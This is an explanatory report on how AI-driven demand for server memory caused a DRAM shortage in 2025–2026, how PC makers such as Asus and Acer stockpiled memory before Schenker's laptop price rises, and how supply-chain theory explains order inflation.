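# Memory stockpiling by PC makers and the laptop price rises of September 2026

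## Why PC memory ran short and how PC makers buy it

The German laptop maker Schenker raised its prices on 18 September 2026 and had raised them again by 2 October. Both rises stemmed from a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which began in 2025 as companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) bought a growing share of the world's memory production capacity. PC makers responded by buying memory well before they needed it and by charging more for their machines.

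### The kinds of memory in a computer

A computer keeps the data it is working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), commonly called RAM. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away when the power goes off. DDR5 is the current standard generation of DRAM for PCs and servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor. Phones and many thin laptops use LPDDR, a low-power variety that the manufacturer usually solders to the main board. Other laptops use SO-DIMMs, small plug-in modules that each hold several DDR5 chips. Servers use larger modules called RDIMMs. Manufacturers measure a chip's capacity in gigabits (Gb) and a module's in gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so a 16 GB SO-DIMM needs eight 16 Gb chips.

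High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but its chips are stacked right beside an AI processor and supply it with data far faster than a plug-in module could. Analysts call all other DRAM "conventional", and most published price figures cover only conventional DRAM. NAND flash is a separate technology that keeps its contents without power. PC makers buy it inside solid-state drives (SSDs). Its price also climbed steeply in 2026, so laptop makers faced rising prices for both DRAM and NAND.

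### Where the factory capacity went

A DRAM factory can process only so many silicon wafers a month. HBM takes more of that capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM, so moving a wafer from PC memory to HBM removes more bits from the PC market than it adds to the AI market. Oreskovic (2026), in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip*, quotes Deutsche Bank analysts who say memory production is becoming "a zero-sum game" between AI servers and everything else.

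TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that surveys memory prices, estimated in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that HBM3e, then the leading generation of HBM, was priced at more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. It expected DDR5 to become the more profitable of the two from early 2026 because DDR5 prices were rising so fast. This was not good news for PC buyers, because the DDR5 that memory makers wanted to produce was for servers.

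By then, cloud companies had widened their purchases. Running a trained AI model for users (inference) takes many general-purpose servers as well as specialised AI machines, and TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes the price surge of late 2025 to large additional orders for RDIMMs of all sizes. According to figures from Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), published by the Chinese news site ifeng, cloud AI systems used to have four graphics processors for every central processor and now have two. Each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. HBM revenue almost doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because revenue from conventional DRAM grew faster.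 HBM therefore explains only part of the laptop memory shortage, since by 2026 ordinary server modules were also competing for the same wafers and their buyers had more money.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. These companies readily accepted price increases, and according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), other customers then had to do the same to keep their place in line for supply. According to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), memory makers were still delivering the volumes they had promised PC makers and module makers for the year in July 2026, but they kept moving capacity to servers, which left less for PCs beyond those commitments.

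Memory supply responds to high prices more slowly than supply in most industries because a memory factory takes two to three years to build and bring into production, as Oreskovic notes. In the meantime, memory makers depend mainly on finer manufacturing processes, which fit more bits onto each wafer. The gain has been small. According to Counterpoint, DRAM shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4%, apparently from a year earlier, while revenue grew to 4.7 times its year-earlier level. Higher prices account for nearly all of the revenue growth, which implies that the average bit of DRAM cost about four and a half times as much.

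### From the memory maker to the shop

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Their chips reach laptops by two main routes.

A large PC maker such as Lenovo, HP or Dell buys memory directly from the manufacturers. It usually negotiates the price itself, even though a contract manufacturer, typically a Taiwanese company such as Quanta or Compal, assembles the laptop. The finished laptop then goes to a distributor, a retail chain or the customer.

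The other route runs through module makers, such as Kingston or Taiwan's Team Group. They buy chips, mount them on SO-DIMMs and other modules, and sell these under their own brands to distributors, shops and smaller PC makers. System builders, which assemble computers to order, typically get their memory this way, buying finished modules in modest lots. For laptops, they generally start from a "barebone", a chassis with screen, keyboard and main board already in place, and add the memory and SSD that the customer has chosen.

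In a shortage, the two buying routes overlap. Memory makers cut shipments to both PC makers and module makers in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). PC makers that received only part of their orders had to buy the rest at higher prices, from either memory makers or module makers. Large brands then bid for modules against the small companies that had no other source.

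### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

The contract price is what a large buyer negotiates with a memory maker for a period, usually a quarter. The talks often run well into that quarter. On 29 October 2025, buyers and sellers were still settling prices for October to December. In *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), TrendForce expected one supplier to finish its second-quarter prices for phone memory only in late May. The two sides also agree on an allocation, the quantity the memory maker will deliver, which matters during a shortage because a good price is of little use to a buyer who can get only a small amount of memory.

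The spot price is the price of memory for immediate delivery on the open market, where traders, distributors and module makers deal in far smaller volumes. It can change daily. *存储热潮持续！三星DRAM四季度再涨价20%，较一年前贵近3倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe (财联社), puts spot prices as much as 30–50% above what customers with long-term agreements pay. But the gap varies. In April 2026, the spot market cooled because holders of memory were selling off inventory, while contract prices kept rising, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Apr. 2026* (2026).

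A long-term agreement covers several quarters or years, commits the memory maker to a volume, and often limits how far the price can move. Samsung's agreements use advance payments, while SK Hynix's use prices that follow the market, according to the Korean agency Newspim (이, 2026, *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'*). Evertiq reports that by December 2026 nearly half of the volume customers were buying came under price ceilings of this kind.

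Those ceilings protect the buyers who have them and shift the increases onto everyone else. As an illustration, suppose half of all memory is sold under agreements that limit the price rise to 5%. For the average price to rise by 15%, the price of the other half must rise by 25%. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) describes the same effect for server memory. TrendForce expected that from the third quarter of 2026, the increases would come mainly from customers without agreements and from extra volumes bought by customers with them.

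Small PC makers are at a disadvantage in this system. They order too little to negotiate directly with memory makers, and they can seldom promise volumes years ahead or pay for them in advance. They buy instead from distributors and module makers, whose prices depend on what replacement stock will cost, which is close to the spot price. Small makers' supply is also less certain. Cailianshe reports that Team Group, a module maker, warned that memory would become harder to obtain even for customers willing to pay high prices. Small companies without fixed contracts can benefit immediately when spot prices dip, as they did in April, but this helped them little over 2026 as a whole.

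### Contract prices from late 2025 to late 2026

The table gives TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM. Each percentage is the change from the quarter before.

| Quarter | Forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | 8–13%, later 18–23% | 45–50% |
| 1Q26 | 55–60%, later 90–95% (PC DRAM 105–110%) | 93–98% |
| 2Q26 | 58–63% | none given |
| 3Q26 | 13–18% (still an estimate in October) | none given |
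| 4Q26 | 10–15% | quarter not over |

Both settled figures were above the last forecast shown, and the one for the fourth quarter of 2025 was far above it. The figure for PC DRAM in the first quarter of 2026, from Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse*, is also a forecast, and at the time it was the largest quarterly rise on record. For the second quarter, TrendForce repeated its forecast of 58–63% on 1 June, two months into the quarter, but its *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* gives no settled price. The last two rows come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

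Multiplied together, the price changes up to the third quarter of 2026 make conventional DRAM 5.0 to 5.7 times as expensive as a year earlier. The smaller percentage rises of late 2026 brought PC makers no relief, because a rise of 13–18% on prices that had already more than quadrupled adds 57–87% of the original price, more in dollars than the 45–50% rise of late 2025. Cailianshe puts the contract price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip at $8.70 in October 2025 and about $48 in September 2026. At those prices, the eight chips in a 16 GB module went from about $70 to $384. The $48 price may be high for a typical buyer, since at Counterpoint's third-quarter average for all DRAM, $1.90 per gigabit, the same chip would cost about $30.

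Some reports in October 2026 gave much larger increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. These figures appear in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short Cailianshe item on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney, which credits them to TrendForce "citing multiple reports". The item doesn't specify a memory maker or a type of DRAM. It also includes a forecast of a rise of about 20% for the fourth quarter, although TrendForce had just forecast 10–15% from its own survey. The numbers most likely came through TrendForce's news desk, which works independently of its researchers and relays what other outlets publish. For instance, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) relays a report from the Korean newspaper ETNews about a single company.

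It remains unclear whose prices they were, but several sellers and products did see rises of roughly that size. TrendForce estimated that LPDDR4X, a type of phone memory, would go up by at least 70–75% in the second quarter. For the third quarter, Li (2026), in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, reported that suppliers were signalling rises of about 30%, and more for server modules. SK Hynix's revenue grew by 43% that quarter, helped by sharp price increases for cloud customers. Samsung's prices fit less well, and published accounts of them disagree. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Is Increasing LPDDR And Commodity DRAM Prices By Over 20%*, gives 50–60% for the second quarter, while Cailianshe gives 30%.

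Industry revenue offers a rough check on these figures. In the second quarter, revenue rose by 59.5% and shipments grew modestly, so the average price of all DRAM must have risen by less than 59.5%. Conventional DRAM prices could have risen somewhat faster because HBM prices were falling, so 80% is high but not impossible. The 40% for the third quarter is harder to believe. Revenue grew by 24.5%, so a 40% rise in the average price would mean that shipments fell by about 11%, when TrendForce had expected them to grow a little. But TrendForce's own estimate of an 8–13% rise in the average price, including HBM, looks too low, because shipments would have had to grow by 10–15% to produce the reported revenue. The true market-wide rise in the third quarter was probably above TrendForce's range and well below 40%.

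TrendForce expects memory prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter because long-term agreements cap them and PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. Neither reason means that memory has become easier to get. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading memory makers to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that total shipments will grow, unless the sources mean the memory left over for customers outside the big server contracts. PC makers were still buying aggressively in October because they expected supply to be tight in 2027.

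## Which PC makers stockpiled memory, and when

Asus and Acer, two large Taiwanese PC makers, acknowledged buying parts ahead of need, and both had unusually large inventories by mid-2026. Unnamed sources said MSI, a Taiwanese maker best known for gaming laptops, was also stockpiling. TrendForce's research suggests that laptop brands in general were doing the same, though it doesn't name specific companies. The buying was under way by November 2025 and continued into October 2026, by which time PC makers had become choosier about what they stocked.

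### The reports of November 2025

The phrase "panic buying" comes from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Han and Li reported panic purchases across the supply chain in *Memory panic buying grips tech industry as shortage extends to 2027* on 14 November 2025. They wrote that Asus and MSI had been "aggressively stocking up", citing unnamed "market sources". Such sources can include memory traders and sellers, who gain when buyers believe supply is running out.

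The English-language hardware sites TechSpot and Tom's Hardware both relied on DIGITIMES, so the three articles are in effect one piece of evidence about who was buying. TechSpot repeated the claim about Asus and MSI and added that consumer technology companies were rushing to build the largest inventories they could. Tom's Hardware's *Asus, MSI, other manufacturers panic-buying RAM stocks* extended the claim to major PC brands, system builders and memory companies in general.

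They do contain two useful details. One is that large PC makers, which normally rely on contracts with memory makers, had started buying heavily on the spot market. A company that has a contract and still pays volatile spot prices probably can't get all the memory it wants under the contract. That was plausible in November 2025 because, according to TechSpot, SK Hynix had just confirmed that it had sold its entire memory output through at least late 2026.

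Asus said that it had about two months of memory, counting the memory already inside finished products, and that this was enough for the rest of 2025. Counted from the middle of November, that stock would have lasted until the middle of January. By comparison, Samsung normally holds 10–12 weeks of its own DRAM. If Asus was stockpiling memory at that point, it had not yet built up much.

These articles appeared ten months before Schenker's first price rise. They describe the start of the price surge and are not evidence of what PC makers were doing in September 2026.

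### Shrinking stocks and early laptops in the first half of 2026

By January 2026, Samsung's DRAM stock had fallen to about six weeks of supply, roughly half the usual level, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). SK Hynix said that its DRAM inventory had also dropped sharply over the past year and that it expected a further fall in the second half of 2026.

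A memory maker's stock shrinks only when it ships more than it produces, so customers were taking memory faster than the factories could make it. Much of that memory presumably went straight into servers, but some probably went into customers' warehouses. The Japanese business magazine Nikkei Asia quoted unnamed sources who said the memory makers had begun checking orders for signs of hoarding, so the makers evidently thought customers were stockpiling.

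Nikkei Asia also described some electronics manufacturers buying old inventory, removing the memory chips and mounting them on new circuit boards. This works only in markets that accept uncertain quality. It looks more desperate than any other measure in the record, but Nikkei Asia didn't link it to any named PC maker.

PC makers could also stockpile memory by building laptops early. A laptop assembled in May and sold in October contains memory bought at spring prices. TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026), published on 4 September, found that the rising cost of DRAM and SSDs had led brands to buy components sooner, and that they shipped more laptops than expected in the first half of the year. TrendForce expected about 53% of 2026 laptop shipments to come in the first half, although the second half is normally busier.

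TrendForce forecast that shipments for the whole year would fall by 9.4%. Combined with this shift, and assuming 2025 shipments were split evenly between the two halves, that implies a fall of only 4% in the first half of 2026 and 15% in the second. Since the second half is usually larger, the actual difference was probably greater.

Besides memory, the causes included a better supply of processors from the second quarter, which let brands finish machines they could not have completed before, and some consumers replacing their laptops earlier than planned. But a competitor's account supports the idea that brands had moved orders forward. On Asus's results call of 12 August, its co-chief executive said that some brands had done so in the first half, leaving PC shipments of all kinds split almost evenly over the year. He expected the industry's shipments to fall by double digits in some of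 the remaining quarters. This comes from 鉅亨網's *【華碩法說會AI摘要】2026/8/12* (2026), a summary that the Taiwanese financial site made with AI from a recording of the call. The summary gives 2024 in some places where the speaker must have meant 2026, so its wording deserves some caution.

### What Asus and Acer were holding

The same summary puts Asus's inventory at NT$339.9 billion (about US$10.5 billion) at the end of June 2026. Asus attributed the increase to "strategic" advance buying of expensive and essential parts for orders it expected in the second half. *華碩毛利率升至17.2％* (謝, 2026) cites a broker's calculation from the same results that inventory had grown by 38% in one quarter and 141% in a year, the fourth quarterly increase in a row. The build-up therefore began in the third quarter of 2025, before the DIGITIMES article.

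Asus's inventory grew by more than higher computer sales would explain. It rose by about 73% relative to revenue, which itself grew by 39% over the year. For the third quarter, Asus forecast that PC revenue would grow by 15–20%, with half of that growth coming from higher prices, and that its other businesses would grow more slowly. *Asus notebook shipments hold steady as commercial PCs offset gaming decline* (Chen, 2026) cites unnamed suppliers who expected Asus to ship the same number of laptops in 2026 as in 2025, or 1.3% fewer.

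But the NT$339.9 billion total doesn't separate laptop memory from everything else Asus held. Servers accounted for 36% of Asus's revenue in the second quarter, with server revenue about three times what it was a year earlier, and parts for AI servers are very expensive. Rising prices also increase the value of inventory even when the number of parts stays the same. If memory made up a tenth of Asus's inventory a year earlier, and the company restocked the same number of modules at four times the old price, the value of the whole inventory would have risen by 30%. It actually rose by 141%, so Asus must have held more parts or more expensive ones.

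Asus may have given priority to PC memory. It said on the August call that memory makers were serving server customers first, so shortages affected its server business much less than its PC business. It therefore had more need of a reserve for its laptops than for its servers.

Fewer figures are available for Acer. DIGITIMES's *宏碁備料推升庫存創高* (2026), published on 18 June, reported that advance buying had pushed the company's inventory to a record high. Acer discussed its stocks publicly three times in September. On or shortly before 4 September, its chairman said that it had stocked low-priced parts in advance, as reported in 三立新聞網's *宏碁：記憶體漲幅減緩 低價庫存與AI地端商機支撐PC買氣*. On 9 September, the company said it was cautiously stocking DRAM, SSDs, processors, screens and batteries to soften the effect of price rises. *Acer cautiously stocks inventory* (Kao, 2026) reported that the company had also noticed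 slower growth in demand for important components and an increase in supply.

The chairman went further on 19 September, the day after Schenker's first price rise. He said there was no general memory shortage, supplies of DDR4 and DDR5 had increased, and DDR4 was in surplus. Natsu (2026) reports in *記憶體真的缺貨？* that the chairman described a confused market in which some sellers quoted high prices and others low ones, and that he expected growing output from Chinese memory makers to push prices down.

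The chairman's remarks don't sound like those of a company in a panic, but Acer buys memory and benefits if sellers think their customers are in no hurry. TrendForce, whose forecasts draw on both buyers and sellers, still expected DRAM supply to fall short of demand in the fourth quarter. The chairman was probably right that some kinds of memory had become easier to find and too optimistic about the market as a whole.

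Acer's third-quarter results suggest that it benefited from buying memory early. Lee (2026) reports in *Acer's 3Q26 net income hits five-year high with all three key margins* that net income rose by 92.3% from a year earlier and all three of Acer's main profit margins improved. Cheap parts bought in advance would increase profits and margins, but so would higher laptop prices.

### Buying DRAM and cutting back on SSDs

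In its report of 4 September, TrendForce expected brands to continue making early purchases of memory in the second half of the year. TrendForce found in its fourth-quarter outlook, reported on 2 October by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, that PC makers were still actively buying DRAM. Yet their sales prospects were getting worse, because the laptops reaching shops that quarter would increasingly contain expensive memory.

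The PC makers that stockpiled memory did so because they expected tighter supply in 2027. A company expecting a smaller allocation that year had good reason to take all the memory it could get in 2026, even if it didn't need it all yet.

PC makers treated SSDs differently. They had built up stocks of finished laptops and filled their distributors' warehouses in the first half of the year, so in the fourth quarter they needed to buy only the few SSDs they were missing. They also fitted lower-capacity SSDs in mainstream models to save money. SSD sellers became more flexible on price because their customers already had stock.

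This difference is the best evidence of what buyers were thinking in autumn 2026. SSD prices had also risen steeply, so frightened buyers would have tried to secure both kinds of memory. PC makers instead kept buying the part they expected to become scarcer and cut back on the part they already had.

### Module makers and the end of cheap stock

Module makers routinely hold large stocks because they buy chips first and sell modules later, so they make a windfall if prices rise in the meantime. Hsiao (2026), in *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades*, reports that profits at China's listed module makers were up for the first nine months of 2026, by more than 300-fold in the most extreme case. Hsiao attributes this to low-cost inventory they could sell as contract prices surged. But several of the largest made much less in the third quarter than in the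 second, which suggests that they were running out of cheap chips and having to replace them at current prices.

Adata, a large Taiwanese module maker, had revenue of NT$17.06 billion in October 2026, 282% more than a year earlier, according to Han (2026), in *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas*. The increase doesn't show that its customers were stockpiling, because conventional DRAM cost at least five times as much in the third quarter as a year before, while Adata's October revenue was less than four times its year-earlier level. If its selling prices rose as much as contract prices, Adata was selling less memory than in October 2025. It also expected revenue to fall in the fourth quarter as customers adjusted their year-end inventories, which usually means using up stock instead of replacing it.

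Stock can also lose value while the average price of memory is rising. The gross margin of Innodisk, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules for industrial equipment, fell to 49.5% in the third quarter. 三立新聞網's *記憶體大廠Q3營收年增579.9% 目標價卻保守* attributes the fall to expensive materials and to write-downs, which companies record when their stock is worth less than they paid for it.

PC makers had begun to feel similar pressure by November. DIGITIMES's *PC品牌成也AI、困也AI* describes how PC buying fell sharply after the price rises and brands struggled to reduce their inventories. Buying early had protected them from higher memory costs, but they still faced customers who were unwilling to pay for the finished laptop.

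### Whether it was panic

One way to judge whether PC makers panicked is to compare the cost of holding memory for a quarter with the price rise they avoided. The fourth quarter of 2025 is a good test because its contract prices are final and the phrase originated then.

Suppose a PC maker bought $1 million of DRAM at third-quarter contract prices and kept it for three months. At an assumed interest rate of 8% a year, financing it would cost $20,000. Another $30,000 for storage, insurance and loss of value would bring the total to $50,000, or 5% of the purchase. That allowance is probably generous, since DDR5 modules are small and fit many laptops. Contract prices rose by 45–50%, so buying the same memory a quarter later would have cost $450,000–500,000 more, which is nine to ten times the cost of holding the stock.

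Buying memory early was sensible for PC makers, whatever the mood among traders in November 2025. They couldn't have known how much prices would rise, but TrendForce was forecasting a rise of 18–23% for the fourth quarter of 2025, and buying before even that rise would have saved them roughly four times the cost of holding the memory. Those who waited until the first quarter of 2026 faced a further rise of 93–98%.

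The case for buying was weaker in autumn 2026. TrendForce expected prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, which would save a buyer $100,000–150,000 on the same $1 million, or two to three times the holding cost. There was also more reason to worry that prices might fall. The table shows how likely a price rise would have to be for a buyer to break even on average, if the only other possibility were a 20% fall.

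| Quarter | Price rise used | Saving on $1 million, less holding cost | Loss if prices fall 20% | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 (settled) | 47.5% | $425,000 | $250,000 | 37% |
| 4Q26 (forecast) | 12.5% | $75,000 | $250,000 | 77% |

The 20% fall is only an illustration, but a different figure wouldn't change the direction of the result. In late 2025, a PC maker could expect to gain by buying memory even if it thought a price rise was less likely than not, but a year later it needed to be fairly sure that prices would rise.

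Asus's inventory grew by about NT$94 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At 8% a year, interest on that amount would be NT$1.9 billion a quarter, about a tenth of Asus's operating profit in the same quarter. If the added parts lost a fifth of their value, Asus would lose nearly NT$19 billion, almost all of that profit.

Buying on the spot market is harder to justify on price alone. At the spot premiums Cailianshe reported for autumn 2026, a PC maker that paid 30% extra to avoid a 10–15% rise in its contract price would lose money, unless it couldn't get the memory under contract. Without memory, it couldn't ship the laptop and would lose the profit on the whole machine. The PC makers in TrendForce's fourth-quarter outlook were worried about being unable to get memory, so "advance purchasing" describes their buying in September and October 2026 much better than "panic buying".

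## How stockpiling makes a shortage worse

A PC maker that buys memory early protects itself but leaves less for other buyers and makes the shortage look larger than it is. Management researchers call this general problem the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy become larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives a standard account of its causes and mentions that demand for DRAM was said to swing much more than demand for computers.

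Earlier research had put much of the blame for swings in orders on poor judgement. In the "beer game", a management exercise, each player runs one stage of a supply chain and sees only the orders from the next stage. Players tend to forget what they have already ordered and order it again. Lee and colleagues showed that sensible buyers would cause the same swings. Memory buyers order extra mainly because they expect to receive only part of what they order and want to hold more stock than before.

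### Order inflation

Suppose a memory maker that can't fill every order fills the same percentage of each one. Ten PC makers need 100 units each, but there are only enough for 80 each. If they all order 100, they all receive 80. Next time, each PC maker expects to get 80% of its order, so it orders 125 to get the 100 it needs. The memory maker can then fill only 64% of each order, and everyone still receives 80.

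| Round | Each buyer orders | Share filled | Each buyer receives | Ordered but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 125 | 64% | 80 | 25 |
| 3 | 156 | 51% | 80 | 56 |
| 4 | 195 | 41% | 80 | 95 |

Orders have almost doubled by the fourth round, although neither supply nor the need for memory has changed.

No single buyer can avoid this problem by ordering only what it needs. If one company orders 125 units while the other nine order 100 each, it receives 98 and they receive 78 each. If the nine order 125 each and one company still orders 100, that company receives only 65. Each company therefore gets more by ordering too much, whatever the others do, but none gains when they all do it.

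Lee and colleagues call this the rationing game. In their model, identical retailers place orders before they know how much the manufacturer will produce. When there is no risk of rationing, a retailer should order enough that its chance of meeting all demand is *p*/(*p* + *h*), where *p* is the cost of being one unit short and *h* is the cost of having one unit left over. If a missing unit costs nine times as much as a spare one, that chance should be 90%. They proved that each retailer orders more than this amount when the manufacturer may have to ration.

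In the model, the retailer limits its orders because it would have to take everything it had asked for if production turned out to be sufficient. That limit disappears if buyers can cancel. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers by the same authors, describes computer companies in the 1980s that expected a DRAM shortage, placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and many resellers cancelled once the rationing ended. This cost the company millions of dollars in surplus stock and unnecessary capacity.

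Inflated orders can raise prices even though they don't use up any chips. A memory maker with orders for 156 units and production of 80 can negotiate as if demand were about twice its output, and a buyer that receives half its order will probably accept a higher price to get more. Inflated orders also make it harder to judge how much new capacity the industry needs.

This makes reports of partly filled orders hard to interpret. According to the laptop review site Notebookcheck, DIGITIMES reported that many memory customers were getting only about 60–70% of what they had originally requested. That could mean supply was 30–40% below what customers needed, or that it was 20% below and buyers had inflated their orders once, which gives 64% in the example above.

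### Higher stock targets

Stockpiling also takes real chips off the market. Suppose a PC maker uses 100 units of memory a month and normally keeps two months' worth, or 200 units, in stock. In an ordinary quarter, it buys the 300 units it uses. If it decides to raise its stock to three months' worth within a quarter, it must buy 400, a third more. The next quarter, it buys 300 if it keeps the larger stock, or 200 if it goes back to two months' worth. In the second case, the memory maker's orders fall by half even though the PC maker builds the same number of laptops throughout.

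In Lee and colleagues' model, the buyer has an "order-up-to" level, and each order replaces what it has used plus any change in that level. One reason to raise the level is an increase in sales. The buyer usually expects some of the increase to last, so it orders more than it sold. The longer delivery takes, the further ahead it has to plan and the more its orders swing. Suppose half of any unusual rise or fall in sales carries over to the next month. By their formula, the variance of orders, a measure of how widely they swing, is 1.75 times the variance of sales if delivery takes no time and 2.8 times if it takes three months.

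Price is another reason. Lee and colleagues showed that when a supplier's price alternates between high and low, it is best to hold more stock when the price is low. In their example, the retailer raises its stock to 100 units at the low price but only to 30 at the high one. PC makers in late 2025 expected memory to become more expensive, so the current price counted as the low one, even though it was already rising.

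Assuming PCs account for 15% of DRAM demand, total demand would rise by 5% if every PC maker increased its purchases by a third in the same quarter. It would rise by 2.5% if companies with half of PC production did so. Counterpoint found that DRAM shipments had grown by roughly 4% in a year, so a 5% rise in demand would exceed a year's growth in supply.

### Evidence from a supermarket chain

For two decades, the rationing game was mostly a theory supported by anecdotes. Bray, Yao and colleagues published what they describe as the first hard evidence for it in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (2019). They studied 1,370 days of records for 3,251 store-product combinations at a Chinese supermarket chain, where 73 large stores ordered from one distribution centre.

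Staff at each store could see how much stock the distribution centre had left. When its stock of a product was in the lowest tenth of the usual range, stores ordered that product on 12.8% of days, compared with 9.6% otherwise. They had good reason to order early, because the centre filled only 36% of orders at those times, compared with 95% when it was well stocked. Bray and colleagues call these episodes "inventory runs", by analogy with bank runs, and estimate that they increased the measured bullwhip effect by 6–19%.

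The stores had no reason to inflate their orders, because the distribution centre filled orders in sequence, in full or not at all. They ordered early because they wanted the extra stock. What Asus and Acer said they were doing is closer to this than to the phantom orders of the rationing game. The stores' behaviour also shows that a supplier can't stop hoarding just by changing how it divides up orders.

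The size of the effect in the supermarket chain can't be used to estimate its size for memory. The chain's prices were stable, half of its shortages lasted less than about five days, and its stores belonged to one company. PC makers had much stronger reasons to hoard because they were competing with one another and faced rapidly rising prices and a shortage likely to last for years. They also had information about their suppliers' stock, similar to what the stores could see of the distribution centre's, because SK Hynix told investors that its own stock was shrinking.

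### The overbuying of 2021–2022 and the collapse that followed

People bought large numbers of computers to work from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and memory ran short. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* recounts how customers ordered more memory than they needed and stockpiled it, while memory makers invested in new production lines. When sales of computers and phones weakened in 2022, those customers used up their stockpiles instead of buying more. By the end of the year, memory sales had fallen by almost a third.

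As a result, Fortune reported in early 2023, inventories of memory chips had more than tripled to three or four months of supply, and memory makers were losing money on every chip they produced. Forecasts put their combined operating losses for the year at a record $5 billion. All three large memory makers cut production during the slump.

Overbuying wasn't the only cause. Fortune also lists inflation, the war in Ukraine and disrupted supply chains, and consumers who had bought a laptop in 2020 didn't need another in 2022. But large stocks turn a moderate fall in sales into a much larger fall in orders. If sales fall by 15% at the PC maker that holds 300 units, three months' worth, it uses only 255 units a quarter. If it also returns to two months' worth of stock, it needs only 170 units in the warehouse and can use up the other 130. It then buys 125 units in the quarter instead of 300, so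 its memory orders fall by 58%.

Memory makers had expanded to meet orders that disappeared in the collapse. Tom's Hardware gives this as one reason they were reluctant to expand quickly when demand rose again in 2025. Overbuying can therefore lead first to too much capacity and later, because suppliers distrust new orders, to too little.

### The memory makers' checks on orders

In January 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron began asking customers which companies they supplied and how much memory each would take, according to the Nikkei Asia report relayed by TrendForce. An executive at a supplier of servers and graphics processors said the memory makers also wanted to know whether demand from the supplier's customers was real. The executive thought this was reasonable because in such times "some people will overbook or stockpile more than they need", according to Tom's Hardware's *Big three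 memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*.

ITdaily's *Memory manufacturers to ban hoarding in an attempt to stabilize the market* described this as joint action by the three companies and as a ban on hoarding. Both descriptions seem too strong. Tom's Hardware amended its own article in February to clarify that the companies were acting independently, and Nikkei Asia's sources described closer questioning, not a ban.

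The argument for the checks is that they stop buyers from ordering more memory than they can justify, which leaves more for smaller companies and reduces pressure on prices. Memory makers can also be more confident that orders reflect real demand, which Tom's Hardware argues may make them more willing to build factories. And a market without large private stockpiles is less likely to collapse when demand weakens.

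Stockpiles also delay price rises for consumers, however. A PC maker with three months of cheap memory can keep its laptop prices down for three months, while one without a stockpile must pay the new price immediately. ITdaily therefore expected the checks to bring higher memory prices to finished products sooner. The checks could slow the rise in memory prices and still make laptops more expensive in the first few months.

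How much the checks could achieve depended on why memory was scarce. Early in the pandemic, UT News' *Consumers Aren't the Only Ones Who Need to Ration* (2020) argued that purchase limits work well when producers can make enough but hoarding empties the shelves, as was happening with eggs. When production itself is too low, limits just create longer lines. The memory shortage was mostly of the second kind, because data centres were taking capacity previously used for PCs, so the checks could change who got memory but not increase the supply.

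SK Hynix didn't think customers were ordering much more than they needed. According to Longport, an investment platform, the company reasoned that customers knew capacity couldn't grow quickly, so they understood that double-booking would raise prices without getting them more memory. Financial News (2026), a Korean newspaper, reported the same view in February, when SK Hynix's stocks of DRAM and NAND had fallen to about four weeks' supply.

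SK Hynix's argument is weak if memory makers allocate supply by order size. Double-booking doesn't help buyers as a group, but a single buyer that does it takes memory from the others, and knowing that total supply is fixed makes this more tempting. The argument makes more sense if memory makers use some other rule. A memory maker's employee told Nikkei Asia that past relationships mattered, and that customers who had cut prices and orders hard in weak years now came last. This resembles Lee and colleagues' recommendation to allocate supply by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. Allocating by past sales removes most of the reason to inflate orders, but it leaves small and new customers with little.

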